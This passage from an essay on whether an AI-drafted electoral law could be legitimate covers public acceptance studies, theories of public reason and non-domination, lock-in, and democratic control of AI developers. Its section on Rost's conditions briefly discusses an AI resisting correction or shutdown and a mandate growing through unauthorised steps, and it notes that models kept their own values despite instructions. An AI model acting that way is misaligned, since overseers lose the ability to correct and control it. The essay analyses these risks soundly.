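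The wording of the questions may explain part of these results. One of the two items on trust was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants who had just read about a faster service had reason to agree. One of the items on control mentioned "anonymous forces", which sounds like a description of an AI. The comparison also slightly favored human officials, because the descriptions of them mentioned no drawbacks, although a welfare office run entirely by people can also be slow, secretive and almost impossible to argue with.

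Still, the experiment makes it hard to interpret a rise in trust as general approval, because perceived control fell. A government that measured only trust after introducing an AI would have missed that fall.

### What people will pay for a say

The mixed arrangements in the German experiments did worse only on participation. How much that matters depends on whether people value having a say for its own sake or for what it gets them. *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) describes a tax experiment designed to separate these two motives, in which participants could pay to influence where their taxes went.

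The 98 participants, nearly all of them students in Trento, Italy, each owed 30 units in tax, but nobody checked whether they paid. On average, they paid 4.3 units under the random draw, 8.2 when the most popular organisation received everything, 10.9 when the top three shared the money, and 11.5 when each organisation's share matched its support.

Participants would also give up between 4 and 5 units to avoid the random draw, almost entirely because they expected organisations they approved of to win a vote. Nearly everyone was happy to support the Red Cross and the local hospital, and few wanted to fund the army or the tax authority.

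Participants did, however, pay more tax when they had a say, even after the researchers allowed for how well the expected winners matched their own preferences. So having influence seems to make people more willing to contribute, whatever their reason for wanting it. Participants who approved of fewer organisations paid less, and greater influence didn't remove this difference.

The experiment involved no AI, but it suggests how participants might have responded if an AI had chosen the hospital and the Red Cross without asking anybody. They might have paid little to take the decision away from it, but also paid less tax than if they had voted for the same result. The difference in tax could be smaller in practice, because participants stated what they would pay under all four arrangements, and comparing them side by side may have exaggerated it.

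Outside the laboratory, a belief in legitimacy doesn't always lead to compliance. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states*, a study of participatory budgeting, reports that taking part gave people a lasting sense that the government was more legitimate but had no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Supporters of the governing party became more willing to pay, while others became less willing. If the deadlocked country consulted everyone about its new electoral system, the regional party's voters might likewise become more hostile, even as the national average improved.

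### What changes people's minds

How people feel about AI predicts their support for its use in politics better than their politics does. If two British people are alike in the other respects that Pickering and colleagues measured, but one rates the statement that AI has many beneficial applications at 2 out of 7 and the other at 6, the second person's predicted support for AI that helps members of parliament is about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. The same gap in trust in government predicts a difference of only about 0.2 points. For AI that replaces politicians, trust in government made no reliable difference in Britain and a small one in Japan.

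British graduates were more supportive than non-graduates of AI that helps politicians, but less supportive of AI that replaces them. British people on the political right were somewhat more favourable to both uses, while in Japan political ideology was not reliably associated with support. These are survey correlations, so they can't establish that making people less afraid of AI would make them accept it in parliament.

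Acceptance also depends on what people value in democracy. A 2023 German study by Pascal König, as summarised by Pickering and colleagues, found more scepticism among people who value participation or liberal democracy, especially about AI at higher levels of authority. People who judge democracy mainly by its results were more favourable. This divide is similar to the disagreement between the procedural and instrumental views of legitimacy. Better forecasts from an AI may therefore do little to persuade the people who object to it most.

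Safeguards seem to make people more willing to accept AI in government. In a 2023 British experiment by Horvath and colleagues, people were more supportive of AI in public services when the system was accurate and transparent and they could appeal against its decisions. Support fell when private companies were involved or when it was unclear who would share the data. This is awkward for any government that wants AI to design its institutions, since private companies own the leading models. However, the participants were judging services, and a government may find it easier to explain a company's role in a draft that parliament can rewrite.

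Researchers disagree about how mistakes affect people's acceptance of algorithms. Some experiments have found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a small error, although it performs better than humans overall. But Lünich and colleagues also cite work by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, in which mistakes by humans damaged legitimacy more than mistakes by algorithms.

AI might also make defeat easier to accept without making any decision itself. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested a system in which an AI interviews people about their experience of a political issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences beside the predicted support for a policy. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the display considered the decision more legitimate and understood other people's views better.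 This is encouraging because Graham's larger experiment found that advice from a citizens' assembly did not make the losing side more accepting. But the decisions in Fulay's study were hypothetical. The regional party's voters might understand why others want the new electoral system and still mind losing nine seats.

### From wind turbines to constitutions

These studies asked people about decisions and services, such as a budget, a wind farm or a tax return, but none asked about a constitution or a voting rule that an AI had designed. The closest evidence comes from DeepMind's common-pool game, where players preferred a rule that somebody could explain to them, but that game had no parliament or parties.

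People might accept an AI-designed electoral system more readily than an AI-made budget, because the AI's work would end once parliament adopted the system and humans would fill every office. But people might also accept it less readily, because a bad electoral law affects every later political decision, whereas a single bad decision, such as where to put a wind turbine, does more limited harm. Most people have never compared electoral systems, so their first answers to a survey might change after a week of campaigning.

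The deadlocked parliament could test whether voters would accept an AI-designed electoral system by running a survey experiment, which would cost less than a referendum. It could describe the same system to three groups of voters, telling one that an AI designed it, another that a commission of experts did, and the third that a citizens' assembly had amended an AI's draft. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 60 supporters of the regional party, so the margin of error for them would be nearly 13 percentage points. These voters have the most to lose, so the researchers would need to recruit more of them to estimate their views reliably.

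### What acceptance can prove

If 80 percent of the sample accepted the AI's system, that would be evidence that people see it as legitimate, but not that it has a right to govern. Some of them might have rejected the same threshold from a politician, since the EU budget experiment suggests that people judge a decision partly by who made it. Engel adds that the public often fails to notice good or bad government, and that governments can use AI to manage how people see them. The other 20 percent might have a justified complaint that the majority had no reason to think about.

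Acceptance matters on each of the main theories of legitimacy. If legitimacy requires actual consent, the people governed have to agree, although answering a survey is a much weaker act than giving consent. For Estlund, one objection from a qualified point of view can be enough to defeat a claim to legitimacy, and asking people is a good way to find objections the designers missed. On the instrumental view, an electoral system produces its benefits only if the losers keep taking part in elections, and they may stop if they think the system is a fraud.

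People's reasons for accepting or rejecting AI in political decisions are therefore more useful to know than the percentage who accept it. Voters who reject an AI's draft because they would have no way to challenge it have identified a fault that parliament can correct. If they reject it because AI frightens them, the draft may be sound, but parliament would still have to persuade them of that or find another drafter.

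## Must citizens be able to understand, challenge and undo the design?

Voters in the deadlocked country might accept an AI's electoral system today and regret it in ten years. The committee's decisions now partly determine whether those voters could then find out why the system works as it does, challenge it and replace it.

### Reasons everyone can follow

John Rawls thought that citizens of a free country will always disagree about religion and morality, so a government can't justify its basic laws by appealing to any one outlook. He held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse. He used the term "public reason" for the kind of argument that could persuade them all. Such arguments rely on shared political values, ordinary standards of evidence and undisputed science, and exclude even elaborate economic theories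 if experts dispute them. Under his publicity condition, citizens should also know the principles behind their institutions, know that others accept those principles, and be able to find the full justification.

A committee that defends the 5 percent threshold by saying that it keeps parliament from fragmenting gives a public reason, and the regional party can respond in the same terms. The committee would not be giving a public reason if it said only that the model gave this system the highest score. The 85 percent forecast is harder to classify. It is a claim about evidence, but on Rawls's standard the committee could rely on it only if outside experts had checked the simulations and broadly agreed with them.

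Rawls's tests concern whether a law has a good enough justification. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people should also know how the decision was made. He separates three questions about any use of power: whether it serves a good end, whether those who hold it follow proper procedures, and whether they had the right to decide. A justification answers only the first question. To answer the others, reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out what happened, so the people in power owe them an explanation.

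Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to issue penalties for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one directly and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper. Even if the stranger is a constable, she can't prove it, and the passer-by has no more reason to obey her than to obey anyone else. The town failed to give its constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

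Citizens need an explanation of which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether a small change in the data would have changed the result, and which people were responsible. The explanation doesn't have to describe the inside of a neural network. One of Lazar's examples is Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits. An explanation of its method revealed that it averaged people's incomes over time, which the government had no legal right to do.

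Lazar writes mostly about software that applies rules, but he counts setting the rules as part of governing, so the duty also covers a draft that parliament adopts. The committee would have to publish the goals it gave the AI, the data behind the simulations, how the recommendation changed under other assumptions, and who approved each step.

Most patients would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors understand, and voters might feel the same about an electoral system. Lazar replies that medicine has controlled trials, that patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients share interests. Constitutions can't be tested in such trials, and every party on the committee stands to gain or lose seats.

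### Equality that voters can see

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then works out who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that even an AI that could read everyone's views more precisely than a ballot does shouldn't replace elections, because people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. Everyone knows how voting works, and knows that everyone else knows. Each voter chooses what to put on one ballot, and each ballot counts once. If a language model turned a million written opinions into a decision, it would give each opinion some weight, but nobody could see how much.

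Equal votes can still produce unequal representation in parliament. Under the present rules, the regional party wins 11 percent of the seats with 6 percent of the votes, while the AI's system would give it 6.5 percent of the seats. Revel and Pénigaud concede that equal votes don't guarantee equal consideration. But anyone can calculate the present inequality from published election results, whereas an equally large bias inside a language model might go unnoticed for years. Revel and Pénigaud would still let AI summarise what a public thinks, provided that citizens and politicians treat the summary as a guide and not as a decision.

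### Why, how and proof

People who want to understand a law may be asking for different things. A voter may want to know why the committee proposed a 5 percent threshold. The committee can answer without mathematics, for example by saying that it wanted to keep parliament from splitting into many small parties. A party organiser needs to know how the threshold works. A party with 5.1 percent of the vote would get about ten seats, but one with 4.9 percent would get only the seats it won in districts, perhaps none. A court may want proof that the system has a particular property, for example that a party can never lose a seat by gaining votes.

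Electoral formulas can have flaws that nobody intended. In 2005 a candidate's death delayed the German federal election in one Dresden district, and the Christian Democrats realised that too many votes for their party list there would cost them a seat. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the part of the electoral law that allowed this in 2008. A voter could have followed every step of the formula without noticing the flaw, but a program could have found it before the law passed. A proof that a new formula lacks the flaw would reassure even voters who never read it, though they couldn't learn from it why the electoral threshold is 5 percent rather than 4.

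AI is well suited to producing such proofs and explaining how a formula works. It is less able to provide the reason, because the people who adopt the law must hold that reason themselves.

### A simple rule from an opaque search

If the committee can't reconstruct how the AI arrived at its proposal, but the finished statute is short and clear, there is a good case for accepting it. In the common-pool game, researchers wrote a simple formula that did about as well as a network they struggled to explain. Mathematicians don't reject a theorem because its author can't remember where the idea came from. Revel and Pénigaud describe a similar distinction in Habermas's account of politics, where people discover ideas through informal public debate and formal institutions have to justify the ones they turn into law. On this view, an AI's search is one more source of ideas.

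Parliament's own reasons would then have to be good enough without the AI's recommendation. Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A parliament that adopted a rule only because an AI recommended it would have the same problem, even if the rule were simple.

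Parliament would also have to publish the AI's search criteria and the alternatives it rejected, since a neutral-looking formula can hide a bias. If parliament does that, and can defend the rule in its own words, the opacity of the AI's search is no reason to reject the rule.

*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if somebody keeps it secret or if people lack the tools to inspect it. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is opaque because its developer treats the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. People can inspect and understand an electoral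 threshold, but the forecasts used to choose it might be opaque or incomprehensible.

### Freedom from domination

In Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them, a condition he calls non-domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Every state interferes with its citizens by making laws, so it avoids dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it.

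Pettit suggests that people who lose a political decision should be able to see the result as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. The regional party's voters might see the loss of nine seats this way if the same formula applied to every party and nobody had known whom it would hurt. But the committee knew, because the AI's report identified the party. So these voters would need somewhere to argue that the committee chose the formula at their expense.

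It may not matter much that nobody can hold the AI itself to account. Americans can't hold the drafters of the US Constitution to account either, because they died long ago. Once a parliament has adopted a draft, power lies with whoever can keep the rules in force or change them.

A living person must still answer for the rules, however, and Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't, because it bears no liability, doesn't keep a consistent character that others can rely on, and can produce a plausible reason for any choice. If ministers answered every objection by referring people to the model, the regional party would have nobody to challenge. Pettit's standard would instead require named politicians to defend each part of the statute, and a court or commission with the power to send it back. The members of that body should not owe their posts to the parties that gained seats.

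### Six conditions for an AI with authority

These controls assume that people can judge what they are controlling. Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, examines what happens when they can't. Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited area, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

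| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | They couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access | Needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and control the AI | A legal power to override it means little if people can't use it effectively | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI handles only what lower levels of government can't | It outperforms them at nearly everything, so its mandate keeps growing | Better design might solve it |
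| Resilience | One failure doesn't bring down the rest | Too much depends on a single system | Better design might solve it |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and punish | They can't judge the AI's performance for themselves | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Depends on technical progress |

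On this analysis, legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience fail no matter who builds the system or how well it works. Several safeguards also fail together when overseers can no longer judge the work, because their questions and sanctions both become useless. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question and replace its governor because they can see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

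Rost takes these conditions from theories that expect citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, so a superintelligence may seem bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions. Those results show that the conditions distinguish between human institutions, but not that every condition should apply to an AI. An instrumentalist could drop the demand for public reason and judge the AI by its outcomes. Even then, Rost argues, people would need an independent way to measure those outcomes, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the measures were good.

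An AI that drafts an electoral law and then stops would avoid much of this. It holds no office, and people can read the statute even if they couldn't have written it. The test matters more if parliament asks the AI to adjust districts and thresholds after every election. According to Rost, such a mandate might grow because legislators hand over more work after the first task goes well, because a crisis makes an unauthorised step look justified, or because the task's limits turn out to be vague. A majority might approve every extension and still end up with an arrangement it would never have chosen.

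### How a design becomes permanent

The simplest way to make a design permanent is to make it hard to amend. Suppose the AI's draft requires two thirds of parliament, or 134 of the 200 members, to change the electoral system. Any 67 members could then block a change, so the 80 members with list seats could protect those seats on their own.

A country can also come to depend on the model. If an AI regularly redraws the districts by a method only it can run, officials will lose practice at drawing them and parliament will have no alternative ready. AI companies retire old models, so in ten years nobody may be able to repeat the calculations behind the original design.

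People who depend on a model usually also depend on its supplier. Lazar observes that software centralises power as more people rely on it. The head of the company behind COMPAS could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A supplier of constitutional advice could similarly change its model's priorities, raise its price or withdraw the service. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) points out that AI companies write their models' principles behind closed doors and enforce them without outside oversight. Even if a company published a change, the committee might not know how it had affected the advice.

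### Ways back, and what they cost

A deadline is the classic limit on dangerous power. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But a deadline works only if people can enforce it, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless parliament renews it, so the people who want to keep the law have to make the case for it. Choosing the date is difficult because even three governments in a row formed on time, over about eight to twelve years, would be weak evidence that the AI's 85 percent forecast was right, and an earlier date would mean deciding on even less evidence. A parliament that can't pass a budget might also fail to renew the law, which would bring back the old system by accident. Holding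 a referendum on that date instead would at least produce a decision.

Frequent revision has a more general drawback. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people keep to rules, and help to enforce them, partly because they expect others to do the same, and that they can form this expectation only if the rules are fairly stable. The essay also defends adaptation, since circumstances and ideas change, and describes a legislature's ability to alter one rule without unsettling the rest as a strength of legal order. An electoral law is hard to alter in this way because so much else depends on it. If it changed every few years, parties would keep having to reorganise for the next version, and voters would have little chance to learn which votes were wasted.

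Local trials would reveal some faults with little harm, such as a ballot paper that many people misread. Local and national systems can differ, as in Scotland, which has elected its local councils by the single transferable vote since 2007 but still elects its members of the UK parliament from single districts. But a city council doesn't have to form a national government, so a trial would provide little evidence about how the system would affect forming one, which is the question that matters most to the deadlocked parliament. A trial would also add several years to the wait.

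Rival models can search a draft for mistakes. If two models each miss a serious flaw 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. But if half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time. Rost also suggests that several AI systems with different goals could check one another. When the systems disagree, somebody still has to decide which is right, and a committee that can't tell may choose the answer it likes best.

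An independent audit could establish whether the published simulations produce the published forecast. Auditors would need the exact model, prompts and code, and a legal right to see them. According to Rost, the Wisconsin court could not force COMPAS's developer to disclose its method. Parliament would therefore have to secure that right in the contract before it used the AI, and some suppliers would charge more or refuse.

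The most important safeguard is probably the power to amend the design without the model. Besides a clause in the statute, this would require parliament to employ drafters who understand the system, keep its own copy of the data, and insist on provisions it can change one at a time without breaking the others. That last requirement might make the design perform slightly worse, because tightly connected rules can fit a goal more exactly. Politicians may also amend electoral law to help themselves, but a delay of one full term before any change took effect would make it harder for them to predict whom it would help.

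### Public control of the AI itself

All these remedies apply to the draft or its maintenance. Other proposals would give the public some control over the AI that writes it.

The most demanding proposal is Abiri's public constitutional AI, in which citizens help write the principles for AI models. Abiri adopts a process that scholars of constitution-making compare to an hourglass. Participation is wide while the public learns about AI and submits ideas, narrows while a small group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text in relative privacy, and widens again for public debate and ratification. Developers would have to train every powerful model in the country on the ratified text, including privately owned models. An AI court would hear complaints and set precedents used to train later models, and independent auditors would test how the models behaved.

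Abiri calls this a thought experiment and acknowledges the difficulties. Companies can't constantly retrain models already in use, they may not want to make a version for every country, and smaller states may be unable to force them. The deadlocked country would need a constitutional process about AI before it could start on its electoral law. After that, it would have to persuade a foreign company to retrain its model. A parliament that hasn't passed a budget for two years is unlikely to manage either. It could put its principles into the prompts instead, but some of the models Engel tested kept their own values despite such instructions.

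In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer the Democracy Levels, a scale for measuring how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to a citizens' assembly that helps set the AI's goals in the deadlocked country.

| Level | Role of the assembly |
|---|---|
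| 0 | None: the committee sets the goals alone |
| 1 | It advises, and the committee interprets the advice as it wishes |
| 2 | It writes exact goals, which the committee must use unless it amends or vetoes them under rules set in advance |
| 3 | It writes goals that bind the committee |
| 4 | It does the same, but meets automatically under set conditions, such as any plan to have an AI revise the electoral law |
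| 5 | Together with other public bodies, it also controls when and how such assemblies meet |

A higher level isn't always better, because a badly informed or unrepresentative assembly can make a bad decision binding. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a checklist covering the quality of the process, the authority's ability to commit itself, and public trust. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but note that the board was never meant to be representative. Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for an AI model, arguably reached only level 1. Binding power can also be granted temporarily, such as for two years.

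The deadlocked parliament could reach level 3 for a single draft. Before the AI started work, an assembly would decide how much proportionality to give up for stable government, and parliament would pass a law binding the committee to that decision. British Columbia's assembly took eleven months, so this would be slow but feasible. However, the levels measure only how much power the committee gives away, and they don't measure how the decision treats those who lose. For example, an assembly of 100 with six supporters of the regional party could bind the committee to goals that hurt the region.

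*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is less ambitious than Abiri's earlier plan and easier to carry out. Its principle of integration requires bodies that people already recognise as lawmakers to set the rules for consequential AI systems. Familiarity means publishing those rules in plain language and a familiar format, with a log of every change. Contestation means that people can demand an impartial review, with a deadline, an explanation and a remedy that corrects the problem.

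In the deadlocked country, parliament could enact the AI's goals as a short law and publish a plain account of the design. Citizens could petition for changes, and parliament would have to reply. An electoral court would hear complaints within a fixed time and have full access to the committee's records. None of this requires a new model or the supplier's permission, so the committee could begin at once.

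Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, however, which the appearance of legality can increase without making rules more just. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the form of law alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even online censorship. A change log and a petition form could likewise make a rigged electoral law look respectable. Abiri warns against procedures that are only for show and wants reviewers whose decisions lead to visible changes. The regional party could test for this by counting how often complaints had changed the law.

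None of these proposals fully answers Frazier's question of what gives any public process the right to bind a private developer. Parliament can bind its own committee but has little authority over a company in another country, though it can still refuse to buy from that company. Several countries would have more influence over a supplier if they set the same conditions for buying constitutional advice, such as access for auditors and a guarantee that old models remain available, than one country would have by writing a constitution for the supplier's model.
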